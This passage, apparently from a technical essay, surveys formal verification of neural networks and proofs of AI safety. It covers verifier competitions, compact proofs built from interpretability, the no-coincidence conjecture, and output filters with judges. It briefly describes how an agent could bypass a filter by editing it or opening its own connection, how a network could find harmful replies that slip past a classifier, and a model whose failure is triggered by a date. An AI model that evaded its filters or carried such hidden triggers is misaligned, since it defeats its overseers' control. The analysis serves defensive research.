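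Yao replies that training would never find such a small target, because a typical path through a high-dimensional space misses it. The paper assumes this as an axiom. But training doesn't follow a typical path, since each step is chosen to reduce the error. For example, $x^2 + y^2$ is lowest at a single point in the plane. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill, reaches that point from anywhere in one step if the step size is ½. Training a large network is much harder, but the difficulty depends on the training method, not on the volume of the target.

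More basically, Yao objects that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, yet would need such a list to provide examples that make the system safe. This may be a problem for a requirement such as "avoid harm", but a safety requirement can be much simpler than the task. For example, developers can easily state and enforce "never output LAUNCH" even though nobody can write out the rules for good conversation.

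### Is there a policy that no technique can align?

Yao's theorem is false as stated. Yao claims that for any list of alignment techniques $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, there is a policy that none of them makes safe. A technique here is an algorithm that takes a policy and returns a modified one. An algorithm that discards whatever policy it receives and returns one we already know is safe therefore counts as a technique, and it makes every policy safe.

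The proof constructs a policy $\pi^*$ that behaves unsafely wherever technique $A_k$, applied to a simple safe policy, gives a safe output. This shows that $\pi^*$ is unsafe before $A_k$ modifies it. Yao needs to show that $A_k(\pi^*)$ is unsafe, but says only that the self-reference creates a loop that $A_k$ can't resolve.

Replacing every policy with a safe one would make the system useless, so a better theorem would consider only techniques that preserve capabilities. Yao attempts to prove such a theorem using a policy with a secret cryptographic key, and argues that any verifier would have to break the cryptography to find the harmful behaviour. However, this policy does harm on about half of all inputs, so if the behaviour survives the technique unchanged, twenty random tests would miss it only about one time in a million.

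Two of Yao's other results are sounder. One is that verifying safety is hard in the worst case, which follows from the difficulty of checking whether a logical formula is always true. The other is that for any finite audit, some unsafe policy passes it, though that policy might fail a different audit. Yao claims in the abstract that alignment through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction, but later describes the results as "not a declaration of impossibility".

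### From "no universal method" to "impossible"

*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a blog post, makes a similar leap in a single sentence. It begins with a hypothetical oracle that determines, for any language model and input, whether the model will ever output a sentence advocating violence. It then repeats the LAUNCH proof, with a sentence advocating violence in place of LAUNCH, to show that no such oracle can exist.

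That conclusion is correct. The next paragraph calls it a mathematical fact that "preventing LLMs from outputting sentences that advocate violence" is impossible. The proof was about recognising which of all possible models will produce such a sentence, but this claim is about preventing any model from producing one. A model restricted to a thousand approved sentences will never output one that advocates violence if none of them does. The post later describes perfect alignment as a straw man that most researchers aren't pursuing, and recommends reducing risk instead.

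Academic papers can repeat the same overstatement. Großmann cites both Agarwal and Yao under the heading "Alignment is not solvable", but claims in the text below only that their results limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from a related theorem. It encodes cases of an AI system's behaviour as strings and proves that, once the cases are complex enough, no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy. The paper states that this limit applies to universal verification, not to certifying individual cases, and recommends giving each case its own certificate.

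## What has been proved about particular trained networks?

People have proved many properties of particular trained networks, but mostly of small networks or over small ranges of inputs. Most of these proofs come from automatic tools that calculate bounds on a network's output. An example with two units shows how the tools work and why a sound tool can fail to prove a true claim.

### Bounding a network with two units

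Take the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. We want to prove that the output is never more than 1.

*Interval arithmetic* works out a range for each step from the ranges before it.

1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ each lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
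3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that $f \le 2$, but a tool that used only this method would have to report "unknown" for the claim that $f \le 1$. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as independent, even though they can't both output 1. The first outputs 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and the second only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.

Splitting the problem into two cases gives the true bound. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second unit outputs 0, so $f = x_1 - x_2 \le 1$. Otherwise the first unit outputs 0, so $f = x_2 - x_1 \le 1$.

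Verification tools automate this through *branching*. They can split on whether a unit is on or off, as we just did, or divide the range of inputs. Suppose we divide the square of inputs into four quarters and use interval arithmetic on each. When both inputs are at most ½, each difference lies between −½ and ½, so each unit outputs at most ½ and their sum is at most 1. When $x_1$ is at least ½ and $x_2$ is at most ½, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0. The other two quarters work the same way, so $f \le 1$ everywhere.

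Another method, *linear bound propagation*, keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z) \le (z + 1)/2$. Applying this to both units gives

$$f \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel, so this method proves the claim in one pass without branching.

Linear bounds fail on other networks. Earlier, we built a network from a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables. If no choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, the network's output always stays below $n/2$, but linear bounds can't show this without branching. They allow each variable the full reward of ½ anywhere between 0 and 1, so setting every variable to ½ appears to earn every reward without any penalty. A tool then has to branch, and each unit it branches on can double the number of cases.

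### The aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu system advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. A prototype uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores each of five possible pieces of advice. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

A network with 300 ReLU units can have up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of units being on or off. Katz and colleagues wrote the program *Reluplex* (2017) to avoid checking them all. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the program initially allows a ReLU unit's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatches step by step. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. According to *Toward Scalable Verification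 for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this made it possible to verify networks ten times larger than before.

Researchers still use these networks to compare tools. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, making 186 claims. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the original proofs took between seconds and days, and that some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims with a limit of 116 seconds per claim. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved many of them in about two seconds each.

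The tools proved 139 of the claims and refuted the other 47 by finding, for each, an input on which the network breaks the rule. A developer can use such an input to repair the network or to discover that the rule was too strict.

### The 2026 competition

Eight teams entered the annual competition in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools, and its main track had 3,373 claims about 467 networks.

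α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the claims, or 94%. It combines linear bounds with branching and runs on a graphics processor. A tool called vibecheck came second with 3,108, although its developers had spent only two months on it and had produced the code with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs covered by one claim | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
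|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around the numerical codes of similar sentences | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Every state of the controlled system, within bounds | About 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
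| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 input values of one image | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to each value in one image | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The overall success rate depends heavily on the choice of claims. Almost a third of them are about the tiny sentence classifiers. The teams that enter tools also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count. In some benchmarks, such as the one for vision transformers, the proposers removed claims that a simple method could prove, leaving harder ones.

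A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every claim about VGGNet-16 but left unresolved more than a third of those about vision transformers, though VGGNet-16 is about 1,800 times larger. Some of the VGGNet-16 claims cover changes to only one pixel, which leaves most of the calculation unchanged. Transformers also use attention, which multiplies variable quantities together and is harder to bound than ReLU.

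Most of the claims about images concern *local robustness*, meaning that no small change to one particular image changes how the network classifies it, so a proof for one image doesn't cover any other. The claims about controllers cover much more. Each of those networks combines a controller with a model of the system it controls, and the claim must hold in every state of that system within the stated bounds. But each state is only two to six numbers, compared with thousands for an image.

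The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It replaces units that are always on or always off over the relevant inputs with units that can be either, which gives verifiers more cases to consider. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck still settled all 120 claims in the Relusplitter benchmark, while SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without branching, settled 52. As with the diagonal programs, a verifier can fail on one version and succeed on another that computes the same function.

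The competition also includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. Four tools got all 100 right within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per network. NP-hardness therefore doesn't make every network of this kind difficult, though larger formulas might be too hard for the same tools.

### Can a verification tool be wrong?

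A proof that a tool's method is sound doesn't rule out bugs in its code. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

The organisers can catch a false certificate only if someone finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that a tool called ACT certified all 200 claims about vision transformers, while no other tool certified more than 123. ACT might be much better at these networks, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed the claims for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that testing on the remaining claims may not show whether a tool is unsound. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

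A tool could avoid this uncertainty by producing a proof that a small, separate program can check, as in the five-state busy beaver project. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a long-term goal for the competition.

Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many tools treat networks as though they used exact arithmetic. As with quantised networks, a limit proved this way may not hold for the network that actually runs. Even changing the order of the operations can change the result slightly. These differences matter only when the output is very close to the limit. In the competition, the organisers check each counterexample by running the network in a fixed version of standard software. A counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it breaks the rule with no tolerance. If it misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points. A developer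 can leave a margin for rounding or use a tool that accounts for it. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The tools in the competition use the weights but don't need an explanation of how the network does its task. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find such explanations by studying a network's internal calculations. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses these explanations to shorten proofs.

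They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Given (5, 12, 40, 7), for example, a model should output 40. Each model has one layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues found that the models all work in much the same way. Each gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the numbers it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. On the input (40, 39, 39, 39), the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention, because the three 39s get the rest.

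Gross and colleagues prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all inputs, assuming that every input is equally likely. Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights of any model with this design gives a number no higher than that model's accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular model. Because the record is much longer than the theorem, they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

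The simplest calculation runs the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

The next proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). This is enough because attention produces a weighted average. For example, if a model outputs 40 for both (5, 5, 40, 7) and (12, 12, 40, 7), it also outputs 40 for (5, 12, 40, 7). Gross and colleagues also save time by assuming the least favourable order of the numbers.

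Other proofs are even shorter because they don't check each possible third number. If that number is well below the largest, they assume it has whatever effect would be worst for the model. They also bound different parts of the model separately and add up the bounds.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
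| Also assume the worst about small numbers and bound the parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts with simpler approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Use even cheaper approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The model is right on almost all inputs, but the shorter proof guarantees only that it is right on at least 70.2% of them.

Bounding parts separately loses accuracy for the same reason that interval arithmetic did in the two-unit example. Suppose one part contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y + z/100$, where $y$ and $z$ lie between 0 and 1. The smallest total is 0, but adding the separate minimums gives $0 + (-1) = -1$. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by taking the second part's average over $z$, here $-y + 0.005$, and moving it to the first part. The first part is then always 0.005 and the second is at least −0.005, so the bound is 0. Without this step,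 the guarantee of 70.2% would fall to 34.9%.

They also measure how much of a model each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the numbers someone would still need to look up. The proof that runs every input leaves about a billion, because the model gives 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The proof that uses sequences of three numbers leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave 4,000 to 8,000. Shorter proofs thus tend to require more understanding of the model. Among proofs of the same length, those whose explanation fits the model's weights more closely tend to guarantee higher accuracy.

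### Why short proofs lose accuracy

An explanation never describes the weights perfectly, so a proof has to allow for the error. In these models, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all the attention scores and is about 620 times stronger than the next. A proof that approximates the scores directly by this pattern allows for only a small error.

Calculating the scores requires multiplying several matrices. Approximating each matrix first would take less computation, but the proof must then allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

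Deeper networks could make this much worse. If each layer could double an error, forty layers could multiply it by about a trillion. In a real network the errors might mostly cancel, but a proof can't assume this without justifying it. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand. They suggest that less strict arguments, about typical errors instead of the worst possible ones, might be more practical.

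The experiment was also limited to one simple task, and the models lacked some standard parts of a transformer, such as the layers between attention steps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on the method, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and presents it as a way to compare explanations. A good explanation, unlike a bad one, should give a tight bound from a short proof. This use doesn't require a guarantee strong enough for deployment.

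### How far are these results from a modern language model?

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related idea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The paper tests whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. The method uses a linear function to approximate the network near one text and adds a safety margin for the approximation error.

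With the smaller of two allowances, the method certified 54% of the GPT-2 examples at one size of change, but tests found some false certificates. When the allowance was raised to twice the estimated error, tests found no false certificates in 450 cases across GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the success rate fell to 40%. The allowance was therefore chosen partly by testing, and without a proof that it is always large enough, the certificates aren't strict proofs.

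The certified changes are also so small that probably none of them turns one text into another. They are changes to the model's internal numbers, and replacing a token would usually change these numbers by much more. Such a result could still be evidence of how stable the model's calculations are, but it doesn't cover rewordings of a prompt.

The Flan-U-PaLM model that Schuurmans used has 540 billion parameters, about 4,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. Faster computers and better tools might narrow this gap, but the number of possible inputs is a larger problem. To prove that a language model never outputs LAUNCH, we would need a proof that covers every prompt, and there were $10^{5000}$ prompts in the example with a 1,000-token window. None of the proofs above covers every input to a language model in practical use. The max-of-four proofs cover every input, but only for models with 8,300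 parameters and four-number inputs.

The rule about LAUNCH would be easy to prove if the software filtered the output, but there is still no proof that uses the trained weights to establish how a large language model behaves on all prompts. If a claim about all prompts is true and the model has finitely many inputs, the complete table of inputs and outputs proves it, so the open question is whether any proof is short enough to find and check.

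### Does a true claim always have a short proof?

A problem is in *coNP* if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a network obeys a safety rule on every input is in coNP when the rule is easy to check on one input, because any input that breaks the rule is a certificate.

Deciding whether some input to a ReLU network breaks a rule is NP-complete, so deciding whether every input obeys it is coNP-complete. Most computer scientists doubt that NP and coNP are the same class. If they differ, then for every sound proof system with a polynomial-time checker, there are families of networks that obey the rule on every input but whose shortest proofs of this grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

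Like NP-hardness, this result covers a whole class, so it doesn't identify any one network with a long proof. The hard networks can also differ between proof systems.

The same claim can have both a very long proof and a short one. Suppose a network adds up 50 copies of our function $f$, each with its own two inputs, and we want to show that the total is at most 50. Splitting every copy into its two cases at once would give $2^{50}$ cases, or about a million billion. But we can instead prove $f \le 1$ once and apply that bound to all 50 copies. So a claim may still have a short proof even if the first method a developer tries takes too long.

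### The no-coincidence conjecture

A trained network's good behaviour might have a short proof, because that behaviour is unlikely to be an accident. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. Eric Neyman turns this idea into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for explanations of how neural networks behave.

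The conjecture is about *reversible circuits*, whose input we can always recover from the output. A reversible circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits has property P if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

P would be very surprising in a random circuit. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a probability of $2^{-n}$ of ending in $n$ zeros too. The probability that none of them did would be about

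$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, this is about 1 in $10^{445}$. But some circuits have P for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

Neyman conjectures that whenever a circuit has P, there is some reason for it that can be written down briefly. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V that receives a circuit and a text called the *advice*. For every circuit with P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

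The conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if V had to reject every circuit without P. To see why, take any ordinary circuit $C$ that reads $n$ bits and outputs 0 or 1. Build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of $n$ bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. It leaves $x$ and $y$ unchanged, and reverses every bit of $z$ only if $C(x) = 0$. When $z$ is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when $C(x) = 1$. The new circuit therefore has P exactly when $C$ never outputs 1, so recognising P is as hard as every problem in coNP. (A footnote in the post gives this construction but mistakenly says that P holds when $C$ *can* output 1.)

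Requiring V to be right only about most random circuits makes the conjecture more plausible, but V is then not a sound verifier. Neyman gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Such a circuit has P with probability about 37%. V has to accept all the circuits that have P, and if nothing visible distinguishes them from the other 63%, it will probably accept those as well. Advice that V accepts is therefore evidence for P but not a proof.

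This difference matters for AI safety because a trained network isn't a random circuit. A checker's 1% error rate on random circuits doesn't give its probability of error on a particular network, especially if someone designed the network to mislead it.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, because we may never rule out a circuit that has P by chance. In a later comment, Neyman says that ARC experimented with small circuits that have P, generated by a method a reader suggested, and that it was obvious from looking at them why they had P. This is weak evidence about large circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a reply from March 2025, argues that the conjecture and one further assumption together imply much stronger versions of the conjecture. If that is right, refuting a stronger version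 would count against the original conjecture or the added assumption.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on a more practical aim. Its *Competing with sampling* describes this as learning more about a network's outputs from its weights than we could by running it on random inputs. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests could easily miss this failure, but studying the weights might show that it is possible. Hilton's team tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. An estimate could help a developer decide where to look for failures, though it wouldn't rule them out.

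### When a proof stops applying

A proof about a network applies to particular weights, a stated set of inputs and a mathematical description of how the network runs. Changing any of these can make the conclusion false, as small changes to our two-unit network show.

Suppose further training changes the weight on the second unit from 1 to 1.1. The output can then reach 1.1, so the proof that $f \le 1$ no longer applies. A developer must check the new network, even if the change was small or meant to improve it. The check may take only seconds if the tool handles the network easily. Gross and colleagues' general theorems stay valid for new weights, so the developer only has to repeat the calculation. If the original claim has some margin, a proof can cover a range of weights from the start. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, can verify networks under small changes to their weights.

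The proof also assumed that both inputs were between 0 and 1. With inputs of 3 and 0, the network outputs 3. A developer could have the surrounding software reject inputs outside the proved range. This is much easier for five aircraft measurements than for photographs, because each proof about photographs covers only tiny changes to one image.

A proof about the intended calculation can't establish that the computer performs it correctly. A hardware fault can change the calculation even if the stored file is correct. For example, if a single faulty bit changes $x_1 - x_2$ to $x_1 + x_2$ in the first unit, the output is 2 when both inputs are 1. Error-correcting memory, or a second computer that repeats the calculation, makes such faults less likely to cause harm.

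The specification may also be wrong. In one competition benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can list all the images the camera might produce, so the proposers attached a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position and two other numbers. The proofs cover only the images this second network can generate, and a real camera might produce others. Another benchmark is about keeping a small drone stable, but the drone in the proof is a network trained to imitate a drone's movements.

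The sentence classifiers have a similar problem. Researchers take a sentence, generate variations with the same meaning, and convert each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then find the smallest box that contains all these lists, and the tool checks whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. If a user words the sentence in a way that nobody generated, its numbers could fall outside the box, and the classifier might get it wrong even though every proof about it is correct.

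## Can developers build only systems that come with a proof?

The tools in the previous section start with a finished network and look for a proof about it. A developer could instead build only systems that come with a proof. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a developer who rejects every unproved program never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

### Writing the program and the proof together

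Chip designers already build circuits that come with a proof, and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed such proofs in a 2008 book chapter on the risks of AI. No algorithm can recognise every program that multiplies correctly, and nobody can test a 64-bit multiplier on all $2^{128}$ pairs of numbers. But a designer can build the multiplier out of adders. For each 1 in the binary form of one number, the circuit adds a copy of the other number, shifted left to match the position of that 1. If the adders are correct, so is the product, and the designer can prove an adder correct one digit at a time.

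Programmers have done the same for larger systems. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its C code does what a formal specification requires. The code is about 8,700 lines long, and the proof is about 200,000. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team made the proof easier by avoiding features of C that are hard to reason about.

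The 2009 proof assumes that the hardware, the compiler and about 600 lines of assembly code are correct. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, shows how to remove the assumption about the compiler, because it comes with a Coq proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program requires. In 2011, researchers tested a range of C compilers on randomly generated programs and found errors in all of them, but CompCert's errors were in parts that its proof didn't cover.

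In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann reports that seL4 also withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But she accepts that the effort needed to prove software correct has scaled poorly with the software's size.

### Code that arrives with a proof

The person who runs a program doesn't have to be the one who proves it safe. In 1997, George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code*, which works as follows:

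1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy. For example, a program may read only the $n$ memory cells set aside for it.
2. A supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's software works out from the program's code what the proof has to establish. If a loop reads cell $i$, this is that $0 \le i < n$ at every read.
4. The software checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

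The owner doesn't need to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof. If someone alters the program in transit, the software works out the required statement from the altered code. Either the old proof no longer establishes that statement, or the altered program still obeys the policy.

The owner's software is a sound verifier that always gives an answer. It is incomplete, as Rice's theorem requires, because it rejects safe programs that come without a valid proof. The supplier, who wrote the program and should know why it is safe, has to find the proof.

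### Networks that nobody designed

This approach fits neural networks less well. A chip designer puts each adder in place for a reason, whereas an AI developer chooses an architecture and training data and lets training set billions of weights. The developer may not know why the resulting network behaves well, or whether it will continue to. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in a draft of his chapter that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

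*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two options for developers: building networks only from parts with known properties, or proving something about the software around the network.

Their first proposal starts with a finite set of models that provably have some property, and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Any system built from these models by applying the operations finitely many times also has the property. For example, suppose the property is that the output always lies between 0 and 1. The starting models could be one that always outputs ½ and one that clips its input to this range. The operations could be multiplying two models' outputs, averaging them, or subtracting a model's output from 1. Each operation keeps the output in range, so any combination of them does too. Developers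 can build infinitely many systems this way, and the record of how each was built serves as its safety proof.

The operations used to build the system have to preserve the property. Adding two outputs that are each at most 1 could give a number above 1. Joining two texts doesn't preserve "never outputs LAUNCH", because the first could end with "LAU" and the second could start with "NCH". An unlimited loop doesn't preserve "always halts".

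Melo and colleagues say they intend to apply this method to language models. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that a system built this way could match a network trained in the usual way.

### Replacing rejected outputs

Their second proposal works with any network. It uses a *judge*, a program $J$ that takes an input $i$ and an output $o$, and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. For every input there must be some acceptable output $o^+$, such as a polite refusal. If $M$ is the network, the complete system is

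$$F(i) = \begin{cases} M(i) & \text{if } J(i, M(i)) = 1 \\ o^+ & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proof that $J$ accepts every output of $F$ takes two lines. If $J$ accepts the network's output, $F$ returns that output. Otherwise, $F$ returns $o^+$, which $J$ also accepts.

This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, size or training, so it stays valid when the developer retrains the network, and even if someone trained it to cause harm. It also covers every prompt, because the filter checks each output as it arrives.

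The filter requires the network to finish, but we can remove this condition by adding a time limit and returning $o^+$ when time runs out. If the judge also has a time limit, we can treat a late verdict as a rejection. The proof then covers every program $M$. This includes the diagonal programs from earlier sections, because they can only make a verifier's prediction about them false, and the filter makes no prediction.

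The filter has to judge only the outputs that the network produces, so it works even if alignment is undecidable and users can send texts of any length.

The proof assumes that the network affects the world only through the filtered output. An agent that can edit the filter or open its own network connection can bypass the filter. The developer also needs to isolate the agent, and could try to prove the isolation correct, as researchers have done for programs running on seL4. An agent that acts while it runs also needs a filter on each action, because checking only its final report would be too late.

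### All the difficulty moves to the judge

Melo and colleagues accept that the main difficulty in practice is to define $J$. How hard this is depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Possible judge | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a number from 0 to 1 | Compare it with 0 and 1 | The number may still be wrong |
| A reply never contains LAUNCH | Search the whole reply | A user could join two replies together |
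| A program written by the system does no harm when someone runs it | A sound verifier | The judge rejects some harmless programs |
| Advice never hurts anyone | A trained classifier | The judge accepts some harmful advice |

When the outputs are themselves programs, the problem is undecidable again, because no computable judge accepts exactly the harmless ones. But a judge could use Necula's method and accept a program only if the network supplies a valid safety proof with it. The filter would then return $o^+$ in place of some harmless programs, which would make the system less useful but not dangerous.

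Nobody has an exact definition of harmful advice that a program could check. A developer can instead train a classifier to recognise harmful replies, and Melo and colleagues compare their filter with Constitutional Classifiers, trained filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous outputs. The two-line proof then proves only that the classifier accepted each reply. If the classifier wrongly accepts one harmful reply in a million, it would almost certainly reject a harmful reply chosen at random, but a network that could test ten million harmful replies against it would find about ten that pass. Training a network to get its replies accepted could also lead it to produce harmful replies that pass.

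Melo and colleagues point out that the same construction with a bad judge gives a provably misaligned system, because the proof guarantees only that the system agrees with the judge.

The choice of $o^+$ also affects how useful the system is. In one of the paper's examples, a network outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat, which should be between 0 and 1. Suppose the network outputs 1.3. If the filter always substitutes 0, it reports "not a cat" for the pictures with the highest confidence scores. Clipping the number to 1 gives the same guarantee and keeps the useful information.

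### Making the system stop

Melo and colleagues describe two ways to design a system so that it must halt. A counter in the surrounding software can stop it after a fixed number of steps, or the model can have a hidden parameter that changes as it runs and eventually forces it into a final state that no input can make it leave.

They also allow a final state to contain a harmless loop. Some developers make a model reason longer by removing its end marker and adding the word "Wait". A model in its final state would output another end marker after every "Wait", so it might run forever but would do nothing else. They suggest limiting the number of final states to about 32 so that experts can examine each one.

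The other way is to give the system an objective that makes running for too long unattractive. If $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, and $t$ is the time taken, the objective could be

$$U(t, s) = R(s) - \alpha e^{\beta t}.$$

For example, suppose the largest possible reward is 100, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The cost is about 99 after 46 steps and 110 after 47, so from step 47 on it exceeds any reward the system could earn.

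Melo and colleagues claim that this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system maximises $U$. Whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers specified is the *inner alignment* problem, which they were trying to avoid. A counter in the surrounding software doesn't depend on the system's objective, but it stops only the processes it controls.

### What does a proof requirement exclude?

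A developer who insists on proofs will reject some safe programs, but this needn't rule out any useful behaviour when a judge can check the requirement. The developer can put any safe program $M$, even one that nobody can prove safe, inside the filter without a time limit. Since the judge accepts everything $M$ returns, the filter never changes anything. The filtered program therefore computes the same function as $M$, and it has a two-line safety proof.

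For example, the earlier agent searches for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, a filter that blocks LAUNCH makes the agent easy to prove safe without changing what it does. The only drawback is the time the judge takes.

Requiring a proof of halting is different, because it does exclude some behaviour. Suppose every program in some language halts, and a computer can list the programs that turn one whole number into another as $f_0, f_1, f_2$ and so on. Define

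$$d(n) = f_n(n) + 1.$$

We can compute $d(n)$ by running the $n$-th program on $n$ and adding 1, and this always finishes. But $d$ gives a different answer from $f_n$ on input $n$, so it differs from every function on the list. No program in the language computes $d$, although a program in an ordinary language does. For the same reason, the language can't express its own interpreter, the program that runs any program on the list. The argument also applies to a list of programs that can be proved to halt from fixed axioms, as long as those axioms never prove that a non-halting program halts.

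Requiring a proof that a program halts rules out little in practice. A developer can add a step limit to any program and easily prove that the result halts. With a limit of $10^{100}$ steps, the program still gives every answer that a real computer could finish calculating. Limits short enough to be useful for safety do exclude long tasks, but that is due to the choice of limit, not the requirement of a proof.

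The amount of work a proof takes is a more serious objection. Ammann mentions an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At the rate of the seL4 project, proving that much code correct would take about 37 person-years. A company that waited for the proof would lose customers to one that didn't. Ammann's programme aims to reduce this work by having AI systems write the proofs as well as the code.

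### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods to the most powerful AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their proposals include computer hardware that runs a program only if the program meets certain formal requirements. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of approaches that they called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. Each has three parts:

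- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings
- a specification of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

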